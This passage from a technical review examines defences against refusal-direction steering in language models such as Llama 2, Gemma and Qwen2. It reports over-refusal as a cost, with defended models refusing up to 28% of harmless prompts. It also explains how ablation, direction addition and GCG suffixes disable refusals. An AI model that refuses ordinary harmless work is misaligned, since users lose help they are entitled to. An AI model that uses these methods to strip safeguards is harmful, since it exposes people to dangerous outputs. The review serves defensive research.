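| Model | Width | Output tokens controlled per attacked token | Dimensions per controlled token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
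| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |

Within the Pythia family, width grows fivefold and control about fourfold, though one of the four narrower models is at least as easy to control as the widest. Across families, width matters less than other differences between models, since control varies threefold among the three models with a width of 2,048.

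Fort also ran a cleaner test within Pythia 1.4B, letting the attack change only a random fraction of the coordinates, down to one-eighth. The attack's control fell in proportion to that fraction. Because the model stayed the same, only the number of available dimensions can explain the drop.

Fort's law describes a much harder task than getting past refusal. Forcing 100 exact tokens means controlling about 1,600 bits of output, while the choice to refuse or comply is closer to one bit. At 25 input bits per output bit, the highest figure in the Pythia family, controlling that choice would take fewer than two 16-bit coordinates. By this rough estimate, a 64-dimensional space, which holds 1,024 bits, would be enough for about 40 yes-or-no decisions. So even if the law is right about width, it gives no reason to expect that halving the width would protect refusal. Fort also searched for the best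 perturbation in each case, while direction ablation removes the same direction for every prompt.

### Superposition: why fewer dimensions might do harm

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, so the extra features have to overlap. If a hidden state is the sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ of features with strengths aᵢ and unit directions vᵢ, then reading feature j with a dot product gives

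vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summing over every i other than j

The second term is called interference. For example, three features in a plane can be at most 120° apart, where each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Activating one feature with strength 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. In three dimensions, the features could be perpendicular and would not interfere.

Interference is tolerable on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can look for an input that slightly activates many features whose interference all pushes in the same direction. On this account, shrinking the space makes a model more fragile, the opposite of what Teo and colleagues expect. The overlap between two random directions in D dimensions is typically about 1/√D, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.022 at 2,048. Inside an attention head, cutting 128 dimensions to 64 raises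 the overlap from 0.09 to 0.125.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the account on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data ranging from dense, where every feature was always present, to sparse, where each was present a tenth of the time. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were generally easier to disrupt with a small perturbation, though vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Conversely, training the networks to resist attack reduced the number of features per dimension.

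All of these networks had a width of 20, so the experiment varied crowding without narrowing the space. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier. They could show only that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the hidden states of its attack-resistant versions more accurately, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the width of a toy network. The network compresses its input to m dimensions, then identifies which of k classes has the most evidence in that input. When m equaled k, the network stored the classes as directions at right angles, and all 1,000 attacks failed. With m fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as k grew.

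They could also predict the attacks. To push the network from class j to class k, the best change to the input is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks that they found by numerical search had a cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

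Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck before the last layer of image transformers. For a dataset with ten classes:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Accuracy without attack | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of attack pattern with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

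The last column gives the correlation between an attack's side effects on the other classes and the effects predicted from the overlaps. Narrow bottlenecks increase overlap, and the side effects of attacks on them closely match the predictions. However, the correlation does not measure how often attacks succeed, and the narrowest networks were much less accurate even before being attacked. Overlap followed the same trend in a different type of network whose accuracy held up better, which makes the low accuracy less of a concern.

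A network can also become effectively narrow without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. They add that compression alone does not determine which attacks work, since two layers of the same rank can arrange their features differently. Neither they nor Gorton and Lewis tested steering or refusal, so applying their results to Teo and colleagues' defences is an inference. The inference is stronger for prompt attacks, which change the input like the attacks in those studies, and it is consistent with one prompt attack succeeding somewhat more often on the random-projection model than on the original.

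Superposition could help the defender against direction ablation. When features overlap, removing the refusal direction also removes part of other features, so disabling refusal does more damage to the model's answers. But the loss is small unless the space has very few dimensions. In a space of D dimensions, ablating one direction removes on average 1/D of the squared length of another random direction, which is 0.02% at a width of 4,096, 0.05% at 2,048 and 1.6% at 64.

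### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask when a model can refuse reliably. They treat a prompt as a matrix of token embeddings that an attacker can change continuously. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to these embeddings that moves the model from refusing towards answering without altering its assessment of how harmful the request is.

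To find one, they take the gradient of the answer-or-refuse signal with respect to the input and subtract its component in the subspace that affects the model's perception of harm. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is 2h + s, where h is the harm it perceives and s is some feature of style. The gradient is (2, 1). Subtracting the part along h leaves (0, 1), so an attacker can reduce refusal by changing the style alone. If refusal depended only on h, the subtraction would leave nothing.

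Chen and colleagues prove that each escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from the model's normalization steps, attention layers, MLPs and residual connections, plus a "terminal" contribution that arises when the final answer-or-refuse signal partly depends on something other than perceived harm. Under the paper's smoothness assumptions, each source of the normalization, residual and terminal contributions is either zero everywhere in a region or nonzero almost everywhere in it. To remove escape directions, the attention layers and MLPs therefore have to cancel the other contributions.

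That leads to a conditional trade-off between safety and utility. The proof relies on the fact that two analytic functions (functions that equal their power series around each point) must agree throughout a connected region if they agree on any open part of it. Requiring exact cancellation around harmful prompts therefore also determines what the attention layers and MLPs do around harmless prompts. If useful answers to harmless prompts require anything different, no setting of the weights can achieve both exact cancellation and useful answers.

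Chen and colleagues do not prove that real models meet this condition, and they say that partial suppression of escape directions may be enough in practice. Exact and partial suppression can have very different consequences. The analytic function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) stays below 10⁻²¹ for every x under −0.5 but is almost exactly 1 for every x above 0.5. By analogy, a model could come extremely close to perfect cancellation around harmful prompts and still behave quite differently around harmless ones.

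Chen and colleagues compared harmful prompts with altered versions that the models answered, using five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Adding blank token positions to a harmful prompt was enough to expose an escape direction. Along the path from the original prompt to the altered one, escape directions accounted for most of the shift from refusing to answering, and the terminal contribution was the most consistent part. The comparison is partly circular because they defined sensitivity to harm by the refusal signal at the original prompt, which makes the escape direction there zero by construction.

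Chen and colleagues added dimensions by adding token positions, which lengthens the input but does not change the hidden width. Their definition implies that if the answer-or-refuse signal is a single number, each input has at most one independent escape direction, whatever the width. Narrowing the hidden states would not by itself remove that direction. Compression might even make it harder to cancel, since the attention layers and MLPs would have fewer dimensions in which to do so while still producing ordinary answers, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

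## Defence experiments: two ways of reducing dimension

Teo and colleagues built two defences. With either one, Llama 2 7B refused about 95% of harmful requests under an attack that otherwise removed nearly all its refusals. But extra fine-tuning without compression produced more than half of that gain on the main benchmark, and one of the two defences largely failed on Qwen2 7B.

### Random projection in one attention head

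The first design, the random-projection model, changes how a single attention head compares tokens. In Llama 2 7B, Teo and colleagues multiply each 128-number query q and key k by the same fixed random matrix Φ, which has 128 rows and 64 columns, and compare the shorter vectors:

score = (qΦ) · (kΦ)

The values keep all 128 coordinates, and each layer has its own Φ.

Φ is a Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss Transform, a random projection designed to be quick to compute. It applies three matrices in turn:

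- A diagonal matrix flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates.
- A Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, mixes the coordinates so that every output depends on every input.
- A sparse random matrix combines the results into 64 numbers.

For example, flipping the first sign of the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) gives (−2, 0, 0, 0), and the Walsh–Hadamard step turns this into (−1, −1, −1, −1). The length is still 2, but the coordinates now have equal magnitude, so the sparse matrix is unlikely to multiply all of them by zero.

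With the right scaling, the new score equals the old one on average, but the error for a single pair of tokens can be large. Suppose q and k each have length 10 and their dot product is 50. A random Gaussian map to 64 dimensions typically changes that dot product by about 14. Dividing by √128 gives an original score of 4.4 and a typical change of 1.2. Attention weights depend exponentially on scores, so the token's weight relative to an unchanged token could rise or fall by a factor of about 3.4. A head with a new projection therefore attends somewhat differently from the original until training corrects it.

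The scaling is unclear. The printed formula divides the projected scores by the square root of the hidden width, although the usual divisor is the square root of the head's size. It also omits the factor of 1/√64 that a projection to 64 dimensions needs to preserve lengths. This may only be loose notation, but if the code follows the formula, the two differences together would make the scores about 11 times as large as before and the head's attention much more concentrated, so the defence would change the scale of the scores as well as the dimension.

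Teo and colleagues reduce the dimension of only a small part of each model. In Llama 2, they project one of the 32 heads in each layer, which reduces the layer's queries from 4,096 to 4,032 coordinates per token. In Gemma 1.1 7B, they project one head in every layer to 96 dimensions. In Qwen2 7B, they project one head to 64 dimensions in each of the last eight layers only. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 layers with 28 query heads each for that model, so the projection affects 8 of 784 heads.

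### Training against the original model's probabilities

After inserting the projection, Teo and colleagues fine-tune the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They take their training objective from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It chooses the weights θ that minimise

E [ −Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ( β_t log( π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ) ]

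The symbols have these meanings:

- E is the average over the training examples, and Σ_t adds up the tokens of one refusal.
- x is the prompt, y is the example refusal, y_t is its t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before that.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to the token y_t.
- π_aligned is the probability that the original chat model gives to the same token.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
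- β_t is a positive constant that controls how closely the objective ties token t to the original model.

Qi and colleagues show that each training step is an ordinary fine-tuning step in which every token has a weight of

2σ(β_t (log π_aligned − log π_θ))

Suppose the original model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.5. The weight then depends on the new model's probability as follows:

| Probability in the new model | Weight with β = 2 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
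| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

With a large β, training strongly raises a token's probability while the new model rates it less likely than the original model does, and weakens once the new model rates it more likely. Training with a small β is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Teo and colleagues use Qi and colleagues' values: 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. The early tokens are constrained more tightly because Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

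Qi and colleagues originally designed the objective to let people fine-tune a chat model without losing its refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful answers, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 88.9% with ordinary training, but only to 4.6% with this objective. The objective limited what the model learned from the harmful answers, but Teo and colleagues apply it to refusals, where it has a different effect.

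The weight is always positive, so every step raises the probability of a refusal token. The training data for this design also contain no harmless prompts, so the model isn't directly trained to keep answering them. Even without an attack, the random-projection models refused 28% of harmless prompts in Llama 2, 25% in Gemma and 12% in Qwen2, compared with at most 1% for the original models.

### A bottleneck after the first layer

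The second design, the bottleneck model, leaves the attention heads alone and inserts a new layer between two existing ones:

x′ = f(x W_down W_up)

Here x is a token's hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, W_down reduces it from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, and W_up expands it to 4,096 again. f is a nonlinear activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. Training sets both matrices.

Teo and colleagues place the bottleneck after the first of the model's 32 layers. The bottleneck's output replaces the hidden state instead of being added to it, so everything the other 31 layers receive has to pass through its 2,048 numbers. Those layers still operate at full width, and a refusal direction can form anywhere in that space.

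The activation function comes after the widening step, so the output can occupy more than 2,048 dimensions. Suppose a narrow layer holds one number t, W_up turns it into (t, −t), and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Then t = 1 gives (1, 0) and t = −1 gives (0, 1), so inputs on a single line become outputs in two perpendicular directions. According to the capacity argument, compression needs a nonlinear step like this to spread a concept over several dimensions. The step doesn't guarantee protection, because a flat boundary still separates the two outputs.

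The bottleneck model has a simpler training objective:

E_P [ −log π_θ(y | x) ] + α E_B [ −log π_θ(y | x) ]

E_P is the average over harmful prompts paired with refusals, and E_B is the average over harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers. In both, π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole example reply y, so −log π_θ(y | x) is small when that probability is high. The constant α weights the harmless examples. It is 1 for Llama 2 and Qwen2, and 0.1 for Gemma.

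Teo and colleagues took the harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and had each original model answer them. Qi and colleagues had used the same method earlier and called such data a "utility anchor" because it teaches a model not to change its answers to harmless requests. The effect is visible in Llama 2, whose bottleneck model refused every harmful request and no harmless ones when there was no attack.

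The paper gives two sets of sizes for the bottleneck. The main results list 2,048 dimensions for Llama 2, 1,536 for Gemma and 1,792 for Qwen2, which is half of each model's width. A table of training settings lists 64, 96 and 64, the same numbers as for the random projections. The larger sizes are more likely to be right, because the paper also uses 2,048 when it tests where to put the bottleneck, and describes it as half the width. If the smaller sizes were right, the results would be evidence about a much more severe compression, since a layer of 64 dimensions would discard more than 98% of the width.

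### How they tested the defences

Teo and colleagues applied both designs to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Qwen2 7B, which had already had safety training. They fine-tuned each model on 256 harmful prompts with refusals, taken from a dataset by Qi and colleagues. Llama 2 7B had generated the refusals, so Gemma and Qwen2 were trained on another model's wording. The bottleneck version of Gemma drifted towards answering everything, so Teo and colleagues increased its harmful examples to 586. Training took 4 to 30 minutes on four graphics processors.

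They attacked the models by addition and ablation, using harmful requests from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They also tried to make the models refuse 100 harmless Alpaca prompts by adding the refusal direction. The main results are averages over five runs.

The most important comparison is between a defended model and its control, which received the same fine-tuning without the compression. Each design has its own control because the objectives differ. If a defended model and its control resist an attack equally well, the resistance is due to the fine-tuning.

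### Resistance to steering

On JailbreakBench and the harmless Alpaca prompts, the results were:

| Model and version | Refusal of harmful requests, addition | Safety score on harmful requests, addition | Refusal of harmful requests, ablation | Refusal of harmless prompts, addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, control for random projection | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
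| Llama 2 7B, random projection | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B, control for bottleneck | 0.55 | 0.35 | not reported | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B, bottleneck | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, original | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, control for random projection | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, random projection | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, control for bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.54 | not reported | 0.75 |
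| Gemma 1.1 7B, bottleneck | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2 7B, original | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B, control for random projection | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B, random projection | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2 7B, control for bottleneck | 0.08 | 0.19 | not reported | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B, bottleneck | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

In Llama 2, random projection raised refusal when the direction was added from 0.03 to 0.94. The control, fine-tuned without projection, reached 0.66, so 0.63 of the 0.91 gain came with fine-tuning alone and the projection added the other 0.28. For the bottleneck, fine-tuning accounts for 0.52 of a 0.92 gain.

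The controls look weaker on the other two benchmarks. On HarmBench, the control for random projection refused only 26% of harmful requests under addition, while the random-projection model refused 94%. Fine-tuning's effect also varied between models. Under addition, it had no effect on Gemma and almost none on Qwen2, so in both, nearly all of the random-projection model's gain on JailbreakBench came with the projection.

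Refusal scores across both attacks and all three benchmarks had these ranges:

| Model | Original | Control for random projection | Random projection | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.03–0.14 | 0.26–0.66 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.07–0.41 | 0.00–0.64 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.73–0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00–0.12 | 0.04–0.55 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.08–0.66 |

Random projection consistently protected against these two attacks, with safety scores that never fell below 0.82. The gap between it and the control is too large to be sampling error, but the exact size of the gap is less certain because the controls were unstable. Under ablation, Gemma's control refused 64% of the requests in JailbreakBench but at most 1% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. Under addition, the same control's safety score had a spread of 0.23 across the five runs.

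The bottleneck was much less reliable outside Llama 2. Under addition, Qwen2 with the bottleneck refused only 23% of JailbreakBench requests and 8% of HarmBench requests. The same model refused 85% of harmful requests without steering, so weak refusal before the attack explains only a little of this. Under ablation it refused more, but still only 43% to 66%.

Gemma's bottleneck model also often gave unsafe responses that counted as refusals. Under ablation on AdvBench, 73% of its responses contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 24% safe, so at least 49% contained a refusal phrase and were still unsafe. Under the same attack, 23% of the original Gemma's responses were judged safe, so the defence hardly helped by this measure.

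### Does the amount of compression matter?

In Qwen2, the design that removed fewer dimensions worked better, which suggests that lower dimension is not what protected these models. The bottleneck halved the hidden state of every token, to 1,792 numbers, and gave little protection against addition. The random projection shortened the queries and keys of only 8 of 784 heads, yet raised refusal from 0.11 to 0.89. The two designs also differ in their training objectives and in where they act, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. But the objective for random projection can't explain the result by itself, since the control that used it scored only 0.14.

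In Qwen2, the projection is applied only to heads in the last eight layers. In most of the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the most effective refusal direction came from the middle of the network. If Qwen2 is similar, the attack changes the hidden state before it reaches any of the compressed heads, and the projection could affect only how the last eight layers respond to that changed state. Any change to the direction itself in the middle layers would have to come from fine-tuning.

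Teo and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen2 0.5B, under addition. The original refused 1% of harmful requests, the fine-tuned control 19%, the bottleneck model 11% and the random-projection model 54%. They report a random projection to 96 dimensions, but according to Yang and colleagues this model's attention heads have only 64. Such a projection would make the queries and keys longer and almost certainly lose no information. If 96 is correct, refusal rose from 19% to 54% without any reduction in dimension, and the benefit must have come from something else, such as the disturbance to the head and the way training repaired it. The number may be a misprint, since Teo and colleagues define the method as a projection to fewer dimensions than the head has.

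### What steering does to harmless prompts

Steering towards refusal gives a second test of whether the refusal direction survives. If a defended model no longer had one, adding the attacker's vector should not make it refuse harmless prompts. In every defended 7B model, it did:

| Defended model | Refusal of harmless prompts, no attack | Refusal of harmless prompts, addition | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
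| Llama 2 7B, random projection | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, bottleneck | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, random projection | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, bottleneck | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 7B, random projection | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2 7B, bottleneck | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The increases in Llama 2 are much smaller than in the original model, where the score went from 0.00 to 1.00, so the defences weakened the direction's effect but did not eliminate it. In Qwen2, the direction kept most of its effect, even in the random-projection model, which refused 89% of harmful requests when the attacker steered it the other way.

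A model could behave like this because it is more likely to refuse prompts in general. Suppose it refuses whenever the component along r̂ plus a constant b exceeds 2.5. Harmful prompts have a component of 4, harmless ones have 1, and b starts at 0. Ablation sets the component to zero, so the model answers everything. If training raises b to 3, the model will refuse harmful prompts even after ablation, because 0 + 3 is above 2.5. But it will also refuse harmless prompts, with or without ablation.

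This account partly fits the random-projection models, which refused 12% to 28% of harmless prompts with no attack, but not the Llama 2 bottleneck model, which refused none. A more direct test would be to ablate the refusal direction in a defended model and give it harmless prompts. If it refused those too, its high scores on harmful requests would mean only that it refused everything. Teo and colleagues report ablation results only for harmful requests.

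### Do the defended models still represent harmfulness linearly?

Teo and colleagues conclude that their defended models remain well aligned but no longer represent safety as a linear concept. They support this with probes and with plots of hidden states.

Linear probes for harmfulness were less accurate on both defended versions of Llama 2 and Gemma than on the originals, but in Qwen2 the drop was slight. The random projection still protected Qwen2 about as well as it protected Gemma, so a model can resist steering while harmfulness remains almost as linearly readable as before. The larger drop in probe accuracy may therefore not be what protected Llama 2 and Gemma.

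The comparison also includes only the original models, with no probes on the fine-tuned controls, so we can't tell whether compression or fine-tuning lowered the accuracy.

The plots show the first two principal components for three concepts in Llama 2:

| Concept | Original | Random projection | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | separate clusters | mixed | mixed |
| Emotion | separate clusters | distorted | separate clusters |
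| Truthfulness | separate clusters | distorted | separate clusters |

Random projection disturbed all three concepts, which fits with its poor results on several ordinary tasks. The bottleneck disturbed only safety. This is more likely due to its training on harmful and harmless prompts than to its narrower space, since there is no obvious reason why narrowing the space would affect only safety.

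Mixed clusters on two components are weak evidence against linearity, as the results for the original Gemma showed. Teo and colleagues therefore also plotted three components for the defended versions of Gemma, and the prompts stayed mixed. This somewhat strengthens the evidence against linearity in those versions, but three components are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

Both the probes and the plots use the last token of the prompt at the last layer, where a loss of linear separation is hard to reconcile with reliable refusal. The model chooses the first token of its reply by comparing the dot products of this hidden state with the token vectors in its final matrix. Let h be the hidden state that the matrix receives, w_r the vector for a word that opens refusals, and w_a the vector for a word that opens ordinary answers. If all refusals began with the first word and all answers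 with the second, (w_r − w_a) · h would be positive for every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one, so a flat boundary would separate the two sets perfectly.

The Llama 2 bottleneck model refused all harmful requests and no harmless ones, so it distinguished between them somewhere. Its refusals and answers may begin with overlapping sets of words, or it may not commit to refusing until later in the reply. The probe may also have missed the best boundary.

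An attacker does not have to use the last layer. Arditi and colleagues usually found the most effective direction in the middle layers, so probes on those layers would better test whether the defended models still have a direction to attack.

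## Limits: costs, other attacks and missing controls

Random projection made all three 7B models much worse at school mathematics, and neither design made Llama 2 7B harder to attack through its prompt. Teo and colleagues never varied the number of dimensions while holding everything else fixed, so it is unclear whether the protection comes from the lower dimension.

### Lost abilities

Teo and colleagues tested the defended models on several ordinary tasks: solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and summarizing chats (SAMSum). The scores for queries and summaries measure how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

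| Model and version | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Database queries | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 24.3 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, control for random projection | 22.1 | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, random projection | 1.9 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, bottleneck | 21.1 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, original | 50.6 | 88.2 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, control for random projection | 39.8 | 54.6 | 29.8 |
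| Gemma 1.1 7B, random projection | 14.8 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, bottleneck | 45.4 | 73.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, original | 82.0 | 96.8 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, control for random projection | 81.5 | 96.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, random projection | 27.7 | 82.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, bottleneck | 27.8 | 14.3 | 32.8 |

With random projection, Llama 2 lost nearly all its ability to solve the mathematics problems. Little of this loss came from fine-tuning, since the control lost only about 2 points. Gemma lost 11 points from fine-tuning and another 25 from the projection.

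The bottleneck did much less damage to Llama 2 and Gemma. In Qwen2 it cut mathematics accuracy by two-thirds, left the model almost unable to write database queries, and gave little protection against steering by addition. Llama 2 with the bottleneck is therefore the only one of the six defended models that both resisted steering well and kept most of its abilities, though it also started with the lowest mathematics accuracy. No results on these tasks are available for models fine-tuned without the bottleneck, so some of the losses may come from the training.

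Teo and colleagues suggest that the projection discards too much information in each layer and that the losses compound. This is harder to believe for Qwen2, where the projection changes only 8 of 784 heads. Two other explanations are possible. If the code follows the printed formula, the altered heads also have attention scores on the wrong scale, which could do more harm than the lost dimensions. Or the model, whose training data contained only refusals, may have refused some of the problems, and each refusal counts as a wrong answer. Counting how many of the wrong answers were refusals would test this.

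The models with random projection refuse too much, turning down 12% to 28% of harmless prompts even without an attack. The controls refused only 4% in Llama 2, 3% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen2, so in Llama 2 and Gemma most of the over-refusal came with the projection, not the training on refusals. The original Llama 2 and Gemma refused no harmless prompts, and users would probably notice a change to one refusal in four, although Teo and colleagues describe the rates in these two models as comparable to the originals.

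Perplexity, a broader measure of damage, is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicts text better. On The Pile, a large collection of varied text, Llama 2's perplexity rose from 9.2 to 16.1 with random projection and to 12.1 with the bottleneck. Qwen2's rose from 7.8 to 10.2 with random projection and to 53.3 with the bottleneck. Gemma's values are hard to interpret because the original model already had a perplexity of 529.

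### Attacks through the prompt

Teo and colleagues also tried GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for a prompt suffix that makes the model comply. It succeeded on 42% of prompts with the original Llama 2 7B, 53% with random projection and 43% with the bottleneck.

The rise with random projection may not be real. If the test used 100 prompts, like the main tests, an 11-point difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The test also lacks a fine-tuned control. Superposition theories predict that narrower representations should be easier to attack, but they don't explain why the bottleneck, which narrows the model far more, didn't change the success rate.

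Still, neither defence helped against GCG. Teo and colleagues say this is because GCG does not depend on linear structure, but Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. If suffixes work the same way in Llama 2, a defence that removed the refusal direction should have changed how often they succeed, or at least forced them to work another way. Measuring the hidden states during a successful attack on a defended model would show whether there is still a refusal direction to suppress.

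### A model with weaker linear structure

The theory implies that small models should gain less from compression because they have less linear structure. In Teo and colleagues' test on Qwen2 0.5B, random projection brought a smaller gain, with a refusal score of 0.54 under addition compared with 0.89 or more in the 7B models. The safety score rose from 0.27 to 0.71, but fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.50. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.22 for refusal and 0.18 for safety.

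The bottleneck did worse than fine-tuning alone on both measures, with a safety score of 0.32. But it reduced refusals of harmless prompts under attack from 91% to 67%, while the model with random projection still refused 93% of them.

These smaller gains fit the theory, but they could also arise because a model with half a billion parameters has less capacity to recover from a damaged layer. The bottleneck also protected Qwen2 7B only slightly better than Qwen2 0.5B, although the larger model has much stronger linear structure.

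### The same dimension in different places

If lower dimension protects a model, it should matter how many dimensions a defence removes and not so much where. Teo and colleagues moved the projection between heads in Llama 2 7B, always compressing one head per layer from 128 dimensions to 64. These are the results under addition, with heads numbered from 0:

| Head projected | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety score on harmful requests | Refusal of harmless prompts |
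| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 31 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The main results all come from head 0, which did best on every measure. The other seven heads average 0.73 for refusal and 0.64 for safety, compared with 0.66 and 0.65 for the control. So for a typical head, projection added little or nothing to the effect of fine-tuning, even though it removed just as many dimensions.

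This comparison used the same prompts as the main test, so head 0 may have done well partly by luck. Luck can't fully explain the result, because the head-0 model also resisted steering on the other two benchmarks, and projecting head 0 also worked in Gemma and Qwen2. Head 0 may have a different function from most of the other heads, which would be a useful finding about attention heads but would not support a theory about dimension.

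The bottleneck results depend even more on position. Each bottleneck here has 2,048 dimensions, and the layers are also numbered from 0:

| Layer before the bottleneck | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety score on harmful requests | Refusal of harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bottleneck (control) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
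| 15 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Late bottlenecks left refusal close to the control's level, though safety was somewhat higher. Changing the weight on harmless training examples from 0.8 to 1.2 hardly affected the early bottleneck's results.

The bottleneck after layer 0 protected the model far better than the one after layer 20. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) located the original Llama 2 7B's refusal direction at layer 14. If the attack on the defended models adds its vector at a similar depth, the later bottleneck receives the altered hidden state and could remove the vector, while the early one acts before the vector is added. The early bottleneck must then protect the model indirectly,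 by changing what the later, full-width layers learn during fine-tuning.

Teo and colleagues similarly suggest that late hidden states contain more complex information, which a bottleneck would lose, and that an early bottleneck leaves more layers to adapt. But on this account the benefit comes from adaptation, which something other than a loss of dimension might also trigger.

### More heads, more protection

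The nearest thing to a test of dimension is an experiment in which Teo and colleagues projected one, four or eight neighbouring heads in each layer of Llama 2. They tried four starting positions for each number of heads. The averages over those positions are:

| Heads projected per layer | Query coordinates per layer | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety score on harmful requests | Perplexity on harmless prompts |
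| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,032 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3,584 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.6 |

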